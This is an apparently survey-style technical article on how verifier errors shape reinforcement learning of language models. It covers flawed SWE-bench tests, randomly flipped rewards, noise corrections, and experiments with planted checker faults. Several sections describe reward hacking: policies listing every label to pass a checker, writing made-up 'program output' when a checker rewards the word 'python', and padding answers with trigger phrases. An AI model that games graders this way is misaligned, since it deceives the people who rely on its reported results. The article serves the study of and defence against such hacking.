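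Their training experiment is better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, an open model, for about 500 steps each, using the original checker to reward one and the check on renamed tasks to reward the other. With the original checker, the training reward and the score on renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept climbing while the score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. With the renamed tasks as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the responses that earned the extra reward are the ones the renaming was designed to catch.

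Unlike Zhang's policy, this one had an incentive to list every label. A complete list earns full reward on any task, however hard, so whatever the policy learns about listing on one task also earns reward on the next. The incentive is strongest on hard tasks, where a list may be the only accepted response in its group.

Renaming closes this gap without making the checker stricter about how a model writes a real rule. It would still miss some responses that avoid finding the pattern. For example, a long rule that describes each eastbound train separately by its colours and lengths uses no names, so it would also pass on the renamed task. Testing the rule on new trains would catch many such responses.

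### Software tests that reject correct fixes

Tests can also be stricter than the task requires. Gupta and Joshi report that when language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

Tests written by people can have the same fault. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model sees the description of a problem and has to change the code, and its change then has to pass tests written for the project's own fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

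- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details of implementation. In one, they import a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description did not ask for. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a fix for three.
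- The other 5.1% had various other flaws.

The 59.4% is a share of problems, not of correct solutions, so it isn't a false negative rate. It also doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to have faulty tests. The 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI, a research institute, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

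OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. By July 2026 it had audited SWE-bench Pro too, and it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation. It also reports that the flawed tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, so "broken" includes more than tests that reject correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi also cite attacks that get wrong code past the tests of such benchmarks.

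Both benchmarks are evaluation sets, so the audits show errors in scores, not effects on training. But suppose a developer used GRPO to train on similar tasks, and all eight rollouts fixed the fault but only one happened to use the name get_annotation. The GRPO formula suggests that the update would make that one more likely and the seven other correct fixes less likely. The reward would then favour guessing or remembering what the original programmers did. OpenAI found an example of such remembering in its own evaluations, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model recalled in its reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

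### Checkers written for single theorems

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, studied a task for which complete checks are easier to write. They took theorems from undergraduate algebra and analysis, removed one assumption from each, and asked a model for a counterexample to the resulting claim. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate Python checker for each of the 4,707 claims. Each checker tests whether the example meets every remaining assumption and violates the conclusion.

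One counterexample is enough to refute a claim, so the checker has to examine only the one the model submits. Checking a program with a test suite is harder, because the program must work on every possible input and the tests can try only some of them.

One of the researchers, who has graduate-level training in the relevant mathematics, reviewed 177 of the checkers' verdicts and agreed with 173. Of 101 accepted examples, 99 were valid, and of 76 rejected responses, 74 were wrong. Zouak and colleagues traced none of the four disputed verdicts to a faulty checker. One mistaken rejection came from misleading instructions about the answer format. In the other, the claim was still true without the missing assumption, so the model was right to say that no counterexample existed.

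Two of the 101 accepted examples were wrong. One met the assumptions but did not make the conclusion fail, even though the checker is supposed to test for that. With a sample this small, the true share of wrong examples among those accepted could be as high as about 7%.

The review also found no sign of reward hacking, even though 146 of the 177 responses came from policies that had trained on verdicts of this kind. However, all the responses were to held-out claims, each with its own checker. The review could therefore have revealed a trick that works on many checkers, but not one that a policy had learned for a particular checker in the training set.

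### Fuzzing a checker before training

Developers can also look for verifier errors before training. One method is fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to see where it fails. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers for mathematics, programming, and tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software. Ray generated wrong responses, such as a program that prints the expected result instead of returning it, and compared the results from a deliberately faulty checker and a stricter one.

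The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none. These rates are weak evidence about real verifiers, because Ray designed both the faults and the inputs that trigger them. Adding checks one at a time is more informative because it shows how much each repair helps. For programs, ignoring printed output cut the false positive rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

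Ray also ran Math-Verify on 100 of the mathematical responses. It accepted all 40 correct ones and 10 of the 60 that Ray counted as wrong. In those ten, the right number appeared in the text but not in the required final-answer format, so whether they are errors depends on what the developer asked for. A stricter checker rejected all ten and still accepted all 40 correct responses, although Ray describes a trade-off between false positives and the range of answers a checker accepts.

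A third program, the tool-call validator jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong requests, but it had failed to read any of them. These rejections, like the crashes that Xin counted separately, therefore can't be used to judge its accuracy.

Fuzzing can find only the faults that the tester thinks of. Zhang's method samples programs from the untrained model and runs stronger tests on them. This finds errors that the model actually makes, but it can miss those that emerge during training. In Helff and colleagues' evaluation, Olmo-3 7B, a close relative of the model they trained, submitted no lists of labels in 1,000 tasks, yet the model in training was relying on such lists after about 250 steps.

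Having a stronger model read the accepted programs may catch some of the remaining errors. Zhang gave GPT-5.6 accepted programs from the two smaller replication models, and it rated a correct program above a truly wrong one about 96% of the time without running either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so about 89% of the time, but only 62% of the time on programs it had written itself, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

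## Training with randomly flipped rewards

A verifier's errors have the most predictable effect when they are random, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct. Real verifiers rarely err this way, as the examples of brackets, stock phrases and missing tests showed. But researchers can create random errors by flipping some of an exact checker's verdicts. They then know both error rates, and a policy can't earn extra reward by wording its responses differently. In this setting, Youden's index J largely determines whether the policy learns. Some experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much noise a policy can tolerate, mainly because they used different kinds of noise.

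### From error rates to J

With α again standing for the false positive rate and β for the false negative rate, a correct response earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − β, and a wrong one earns it with probability α. The gap between their expected rewards is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid \text{wrong}] = (1-\beta) - \alpha = J$$

With a perfect verifier, the gap J between the average rewards of correct and wrong responses is 1. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses (α) and rejects 20% of correct ones (β), correct responses get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so J falls to 0.7. When J is 0, both get the same average reward, and when J is negative, wrong responses get more.

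GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which treats correct and wrong responses alike, and then divides by the standard deviation. The division can't change the sign of the gap, but it does change its size. In a large group the gap between the average advantages becomes

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha$$

where p is the policy's accuracy on the question and q the share of responses the verifier accepts. For a policy that is right half the time, the noise in the example reduces the gap from 2.0 to 1.4, a loss of 30%. For a policy that is right 95% of the time, it reduces the gap from 4.6 to 1.7, a loss of 64%. A perfect verifier would reject so few of the strong policy's responses that each rejection would carry a large weight, and random rejections of correct responses drown out that signal.

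Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to predict how accuracy changes during training. In their simplest model, the policy gives either a good or a bad response to a question, and its accuracy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Accuracy rises towards 100% if J is above zero, stays where it is if J is zero, and falls towards 0% if J is negative. The last factor makes learning slow on questions that the policy nearly always or almost never solves. If the policy never solves a question, it can't learn to, however good the verifier is.

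### Flipped verdicts on programming tasks

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems, using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty. They checked each program with a test suite, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran every setting five times, for 1,410 steps, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of those problems.

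The table also includes a prediction of the gap between correct and wrong responses at the start of training, as a share of the gap under exact rewards. The prediction comes from applying the GRPO formula to groups of eight responses, assuming the policy solves each problem 12.8% of the time.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training | Gain, relative to exact rewards | Predicted gap, relative to exact rewards |
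|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | 40% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 23% | 27% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 8% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −158% | −8% |

The policy learned when J was positive, learned almost nothing when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative. The gains at positive J were fairly close to the predicted gaps, although real problems vary widely in difficulty.

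The two settings with J = 0.3 differ by 1.3 points, or about eight problems. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are more harmful than false negatives at the same J. They link this to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts the opposite. Under the formula, once accuracy is high, the error rate falls in proportion to 1/t² without false negatives but only 1/t with them. To cut the remaining errors to a tenth, total training time would have to grow to about 3 times its current length without false negatives and 10 times with them.

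The policy's low accuracy is a better explanation. When most responses in a group are wrong, a high false positive rate gives many of them undeserved rewards, so the few correct ones stand out less. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the predicted gap is therefore larger for the setting with only false negatives (33% against 27%). At an accuracy of 87.2%, the two predictions would be reversed. The finding that false positives do more harm probably holds for weak policies and hard questions, but it isn't a general rule about random errors.

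The collapse at J = −0.1 is much deeper than the formula can explain. The misleading signal should have been about a twelfth as strong as the exact one, yet it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that overlong responses made the collapse worse, because their software gives these a reward of zero even when the program is correct. Another likely reason is that a policy can easily learn to write broken code for every problem at once, whereas the formula treats each question separately.

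The title's question is whether noise affects only the rate of learning or also its "fate", the accuracy it finally reaches. The theory predicts that noise affects only the rate when J is positive, but the experiment doesn't show this, since all the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. The theory also assumes no KL penalty. With one, accuracy settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back towards the original model, and a smaller J lowers that final accuracy. A developer who uses a KL penalty therefore can't fully make up for a noisy verifier by training longer.

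### How much noise a policy tolerates

In some experiments, flipped rewards did surprisingly little harm. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards on a random share of questions. With 40% of the questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when none were reversed. With 50% reversed, the policy failed to learn, as expected at J = 0.

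J is only 0.2 when 40% of rewards are reversed, so a loss of under four points is small. But part of the rise was probably easy to achieve, because a model of this size that scores 4.82% most likely loses many marks for how it presents its answers, and it can learn to present them properly from a weak signal. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

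*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner et al., 2026) varied the two error rates separately on programming tasks. The table gives the highest average test score each run reached.

| False negative rate | False positives 5% | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
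| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

Scores stay near 0.9 over much of the table and drop clearly only near the bottom right corner, where J approaches zero. Differences of a point or two mean little because all the runs used one random seed. Eleven of the noisier settings beat the one with the least noise. Reporting each run's peak score also favours the noisy runs, since it ignores any later decline and picks out lucky evaluations.

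The table doesn't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. In the ten pairs of settings that swap the two rates, the setting with more false negatives does better in six, the one with more false positives does better in three, and one pair is tied. Plesner and colleagues caution against concluding from these differences that precision or recall is generally preferable. They point out that swapping the rates also changes the verifier's accuracy unless exactly half of the responses are correct.

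The effect of flips also depends on how they are distributed. According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues reversed every verdict in up to 15% of groups, and the best score stayed within 2 points of the run without noise. When they flipped 10% of individual verdicts instead, the score fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. J is 0.7 when 15% of groups are reversed and 0.8 when 10% of individual verdicts are flipped. Judged by J alone, reversing whole groups should have caused the larger loss.

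One explanation comes from the GRPO formula. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, reversing every verdict gives eight zeros instead of eight ones, so the advantages are still all zero. Flipping individual verdicts at a rate of 10% changes at least one verdict in 57% of such groups. If exactly one changes, that correct response gets an advantage of −2.65. Individual flips therefore disturb training on questions the policy has already mastered and on those it can't yet solve, while reversing whole groups affects neither.

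Plesner and colleagues also used language models as verifiers. The policy's best score levelled off at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. If these scores are comparable with those in the table, training with the small verifier worked less well than training with a reward decided by coin toss, where the score reached 0.781. Random flips at the same error rates would then be a poor approximation of a real verifier's mistakes.

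### Wrong reference answers

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by Zhu and Kang, examines a different kind of noise. They left the checker unchanged and replaced reference answers with wrong ones, using random answers in one version and wrong answers that a language model had given to the question in another. They also trained with a reward for answer format alone, to see how much a model can gain without any information about correctness.

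Calculating J for a single question shows the difference from random flips. Suppose the policy answers correctly half the time, makes one particular mistake 30% of the time, and gives other wrong answers the remaining 20%.

| Noise on this question | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each verdict flipped with probability 40% | 60% | 40% | 0.2 |
| Reference answer replaced by an unrelated number | 0% | 0% | 0 |
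| Reference answer replaced by the common mistake | 0% | 60% | −0.6 |

If the wrong reference answer is an unrelated number, the policy learns nothing from the question, because no response matches it. A reference answer that contains a common mistake is much worse, because the checker then rewards the error that the policy tends to make. If a tenth of the questions have such a reference answer and the rest are checked perfectly, training pushes the policy towards the mistake on that tenth, even though the average J is still 0.84. More training doesn't help, because the wrong reference answer stays the same each time the question comes up, whereas random flips fall on different responses each time and tend to cancel out.

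Gupta and Joshi report that replacing 10% of the reference answers with a model's own mistakes lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. With all of them replaced, the trained model was also less likely than the untrained one to find a correct answer in several attempts. Training had apparently made it less likely to try the alternatives that might have been right.

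"Destructive" overstates these results. At a rate of 10%, wrong reference answers hurt performance less than the individual flips in Plesner and colleagues' experiment, although the models and tasks were different. Even with every reference answer wrong, the policy lost about ten points and did not collapse as Rad and colleagues' did at J = −0.1. As with the wrong programs in Zhang's experiment, a mistake on one question is seldom useful on another, so the policy can't learn a general habit of answering wrongly from these rewards. The results therefore conflict less than the two titles do. Random flips mostly slow learning, while wrong reference answers teach the policy specific errors that more training on the same data won't remove.

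Zhu and Kang rechecked their replacement answers because a model's supposedly wrong answer can turn out to be right. In one set of such answers, 16.4% were correct, because the original reference answer was incomplete or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Without this check, an experiment would train partly on correct answers and underestimate the damage from noise.

Zhu and Kang consider wrong annotations harder to fix than verifier errors, which they say better engineering can often solve. That is fair for a checker that rejects an answer because of a full stop, but less so for LLM judges, whose developers have found new weaknesses after each repair. Zhu and Kang's concern about annotations is justified, though. According to Gupta and Joshi, they found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions.

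### Correcting for known error rates

If the errors are random and a developer knows their rates, mathematics can undo the bias. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the observed reward with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}$$

With α at 10% and β at 20%, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of correct responses, so their rewards average exactly 1, and the rewards for wrong responses average 0. Individual rewards are still often wrong, but the errors cancel over many responses. The drawback is that dividing by J makes the rewards large when J is small. If α is 40% and β is 50%, J is 0.1, so an accepted response gets 6 and a rejected one gets −4. Such large swings make training unstable.

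The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, β. It multiplies the update for each response by β if the verifier accepted it and by β − 1 if the verifier rejected it. With the same error rates, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct response and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for a wrong one. On average, the update directly lowers only the probability of wrong responses. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to one, the total probability of correct responses rises by the same amount.

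Neither correction has any effect if a developer uses the corrected rewards in standard GRPO. Each correction multiplies the 0-or-1 reward by a constant and adds another constant, and GRPO cancels both changes when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation and apply the corrected values directly to the update.

To estimate β during training, TinyV rechecks a random 10% of the rejections. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,024 rollouts and rejects 624. TinyV then rechecks about 62 of the rejections. If it overturns five, there are an estimated 50 false negatives among all the rejections, and β is estimated at 50/(50 + 400), or 11%. A running average smooths the estimates from step to step.

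The published statistics for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, raise doubts about this estimate. The judge reviewed 9.3% of all rollouts and overturned the checker's rejection in 27% of those. If the judge received a tenth of the rejections, which is the default, the checker must have rejected about 93% of all rollouts, and the estimated false negative rate would be around 78%. Huang and colleagues measured false negative rates of 6% to 14% for three checkers on questions from the same dataset, DeepScaleR. Either this checker was far stricter than those three, or the judge approved many wrong answers, or the run sent the judge more than a tenth of the rejections.

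The corrected runs nevertheless had the best average scores. The table shows the averages over six mathematics benchmarks. "Second opinion" means the judge's reversals count as rewards but the update is not corrected.

| Model | Untrained | Rules only | LLM judge only | Rules with second opinion | Second opinion and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
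| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The gain over rules alone is 1.4 to 2.4 points, similar to what hybrid verifiers achieved in other studies. But in this study, the second opinion without the correction did worse than rules alone for three of the four models. When Cai and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of eight attempts was right, the correction improved on rules alone for only two of the models.

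It isn't certain that correcting for β caused the improvement, because the corrected runs also skipped GRPO's normalisation, which by itself changes how the policy learns. When the verifier rejects all eight rollouts in a group, ordinary GRPO does nothing, while the forward correction lowers the probability of all eight. In experiments with artificial noise, Cai and colleagues deliberately used wrong values of β, from 10% to 30% when the true value was 20%, and the results hardly changed. This shows that the method is robust, as they say, but it also suggests that the exact correction matters less than the other changes to the update. A run with the same update and an arbitrary value of β, such as zero, would help separate the effect of the correction from the effect of those changes.

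The uncorrected runs with artificial noise also did surprisingly badly. With α at 10% and β at 20%, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the training. J was 0.7 in that experiment, and at the same J, Rad and colleagues' policy kept almost three quarters of its gain. Training in Cai and colleagues' setup may have been fragile, in which case any stabilising change would look good.

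El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method, noise-corrected GRPO, with learned reward models. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics when the researchers estimated the error rates from a labelled sample. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Random flips without the correction lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. These runs used a KL penalty but not GRPO's clipping rule. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the noise did not cause all of the loss.

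Corrections of this kind can't compensate for wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang tried the forward correction with the true error rates, and according to Gupta and Joshi it failed. When some reference answers are wrong, J is negative on some questions and close to 1 on others, but a correction based on the average rates treats all questions the same. The only remedy that worked was rechecking the reference answers.

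### Errors that fall on the same question

Both corrections assume that the verifier's errors are independent of everything except correctness. Independent errors would have a correlation near zero within a group of rollouts, but Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 from Xin's test of a rule-based checker.

When errors cluster this strongly, the policy learns nothing from many more of the questions it has solved than it would if errors were independent, even at the same false negative rate. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct responses and three of the eight rollouts in a group are correct. If the errors are independent, the checker rejects all three in 1 of every 1,000 such groups. With a correlation of 0.53, it rejects all three in about 42 of every 1,000 under the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of clustered errors, although J is the same in both cases.

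Question difficulty may explain part of this correlation. If it does, errors could still be independent within a given question, and the corrections' assumption may be incomplete rather than wrong. The distinction matters less for training the policy, which can't learn from the question in either case.

Cai and colleagues also tried noise that depends on the form of the answer. They accepted 20% of wrong responses, and rejected 5% of correct responses in standard formats but 45% of those in riskier formats, such as decimals. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 before training, 17.6 after training without a correction, and 31.9 after training with the forward correction. J, the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the rate for wrong ones, was positive for both kinds of format (0.75 and 0.35), so the theory of random errors would have predicted slower learning, not a decline.

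The correction thus worked in one case that clearly violated its assumption. But the policy could gain little from this noise beyond learning to write answers in standard formats. Cai and colleagues show that when errors depend on a response's features, the correction leaves a bias equal to the covariance between the verifier's error and those features' effect on the update. That bias would be large for a phrase that makes a judge accept anything. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that a policy can exploit.

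### Random rewards and Qwen models

A reward that ignores the response has J = 0 and should teach nothing. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gain largely disappeared on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Shao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's clipping rule strengthens habits the model already has, including Qwen's habit of reasoning in code, which works well on these problems. Other researchers attribute the gain to contamination, meaning that the model saw the benchmark before the experiment. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, against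 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and on a clean benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that strong models can generally improve this way, since some models outside the Qwen family also did. The experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute is still open. Contamination best explains why the gain depended so much on the benchmark, but it doesn't explain gains in models that had not seen the problems.

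Qwen2.5-Math can gain 21 points from random rewards, so a good MATH-500 score after noisy training is weak evidence about the verifier. This weakens many conclusions about how well training tolerates a bad verifier, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Cai and colleagues' experiment with an LLM judge may be an example. If the 500 stored answers on which they tested the judge match Qwen2.5-Math-7B's usual accuracy of 52% under the rule-based checker, the judge's J on them was about −0.15, compared with 0.83 for the rules. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 4.4 points on average when trained with a judge as the only source of reward, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 3.9. Lv and colleagues' result for Qwen2.5-7B should be treated with similar caution, especially since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed under less noise. Rad and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence,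 because their Qwen model gained only 0.6 points on programming problems when J was zero. Other researchers can run the same control by training once with random rewards and counting only the improvement beyond that run.

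## Predictable errors planted in an exact checker

Randomly flipped rewards mostly slow training down, because a policy can't influence which rewards are flipped. But if a checker's mistakes depend on how a response is written, the policy can learn to write in ways that cause or avoid them. Gupta and Joshi base their distinction between these two kinds of error on a controlled experiment, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) by Egashira, Vero and colleagues. The experimenters took a task with a perfect checker, planted one known fault at a time, and tracked each policy's true accuracy. Some faults had almost no effect on accuracy, while one reduced it from 86% to below 1%.

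### Random and systematic errors

The chance of a random error, as before, depends only on whether the response is correct. With x for the question, y for the response, and R* and R̃ again for the deserved and the actual reward, this means

$$P(\tilde{R} \mid R^*, x, y) = P(\tilde{R} \mid R^*)$$

An error is systematic if this equation fails, meaning that the chance of a wrong verdict also depends on some property of the question or response. Suppose one checker rejects a random 20% of correct answers, and another rejects every correct answer that contains a displayed formula. If 20% of correct answers contain one, both checkers have a false negative rate of 20%, but only the second rewards the policy for avoiding displayed formulas.

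Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Whether a fault is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the checker. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote that word during training, so it learned as if the checker had no fault.

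### Sums with a known answer

The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133, which equals 1043.9201. The questions came from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates problems together with their answers, so an exact checker could score every response alongside the faulty checker.

Egashira and colleagues trained the base models Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions with four rollouts each. Each of the 32,000 questions appeared in only one step, so the policy could not benefit from a checker error specific to one question. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the exact checker.

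The table shows how often the trained models answered 500 new questions correctly, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% | delay |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% | delay |
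| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| Rejects responses with a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| Rejects responses without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% | delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% | plateau |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
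| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

In a delay, true accuracy rises more slowly but keeps rising. In a plateau, it stops rising well below the level that training with the exact checker would have reached. In a collapse, it falls to almost zero.

The random errors had the effect that Rad and colleagues predict for a positive J. Rejecting some formats also did little harm, because a policy can keep earning rewards by changing its notation. "Delay" understates the harm in some of OLMo's results, though, since the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps with half of its correct answers rejected at random.

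The near misses show how a plateau forms. With a 10% tolerance, the checker accepts anything between about 939.5 and 1148.3 for the question above. The policy soon learns to land in that range on almost every question. All four rollouts in a typical group then earn a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and training no longer pushes the policy to get the last digits right. Making the tolerance ten times wider lowered the score by only another two to four points, because neither tolerance gives extra reward for exactness.

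Some of Qwen's improvement to plateaus of 64% or 69% may come from its output becoming less random rather than from better arithmetic. Before training, it answered 20.6% of the questions correctly at the usual sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, and 53.3% at a lower one.

### Two words, two outcomes

The "Certainly" checker gives full reward to any response that contains "Certainly", whatever its final answer, and the "python" checker does the same for "python". If a policy only added the word to its usual response, the two faults should have had the same effect.

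They did not, because each policy learned the kind of response in which the word usually appears. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" began with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a Python program, followed by a made-up number presented as the program's output, although no program had run.

With "Certainly", training stopped improving the policy once nearly every response contained the word, for the same reason as with the near misses. Given 16 attempts, Qwen still found the right answer to 90.0% of the questions, close to the 91.0% after training with the exact checker, but it had become less reliable on any single attempt. After training with "python", it found a right answer to only 4.0% of the questions in 16 attempts.

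### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger. They first calculate each response's advantage from the exact checker's rewards, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of responses containing trigger t, and A* is the advantage under the exact checker. The result is positive if responses with the trigger are better than average and negative if they are worse.

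Suppose an untrained policy gets exactly one of four rollouts right on every question. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If half of the responses with "Certainly" are correct, the word's conditional advantage is 0.5 × 1.73 − 0.5 × 0.58, or about +0.58. If only a tenth of the responses with "python" are correct, its conditional advantage is 0.1 × 1.73 − 0.9 × 0.58, or about −0.35. The faulty checker rewards every response containing either word, so training can lead the policy to use either one in every response. If these accuracies stayed the same, a policy that always wrote "Certainly" would be right half the time, and one that always wrote "python" would be right a tenth of the time.

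To test the idea on more than two words, the researchers sampled 10,240 responses from untrained OLMo. They found 149 phrases of three tokens, made up only of letters, that appeared in between 5% and 15% of the responses. Only 30 had a positive conditional advantage. They trained one policy for each of these 30 and for a random quarter of the other 119, with a checker that accepted any response containing the phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

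| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of responses before training | True reward after training | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | to use the phrase when describing each addition |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | to use the phrase while solving the sum |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | to solve the sum without the phrase |
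| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | to repeat the instructions and give no answer |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare, because they spread along with correct solutions. Phrases with a negative advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start and faded if they were rare. The last two phrases in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, but one was twice as common as the other.

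The trigger's frequency probably matters because the trigger competes with the correct solution. The faulty checker rewards both equally, so training at first favours whichever the policy already produces more often. OLMo initially solved about 16% of the problems. It wrote "reason step by" almost as often as it found a right answer, but "let me verify" only about a third as often. Once a policy solves nearly every problem, a trigger can add little reward.

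The four phrases don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary of the relation as the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The product is negative for "let me verify" and positive for "to the result", yet the policy trained with "let me verify" ended up much more accurate. The two quantities have to be considered separately.

Conditional advantage also describes only the average response before training. If all questions were equally hard, the value for "reason step by" would mean that about 11% of responses with that phrase were correct, not far below the overall 16%. After training, the policy was correct about 2% of the time. The phrase must have appeared both in real attempts and in responses that just repeated the instructions, and the checker rewarded both equally. Training led the policy to repeat the instructions, which would have been hard to predict from the initial average.

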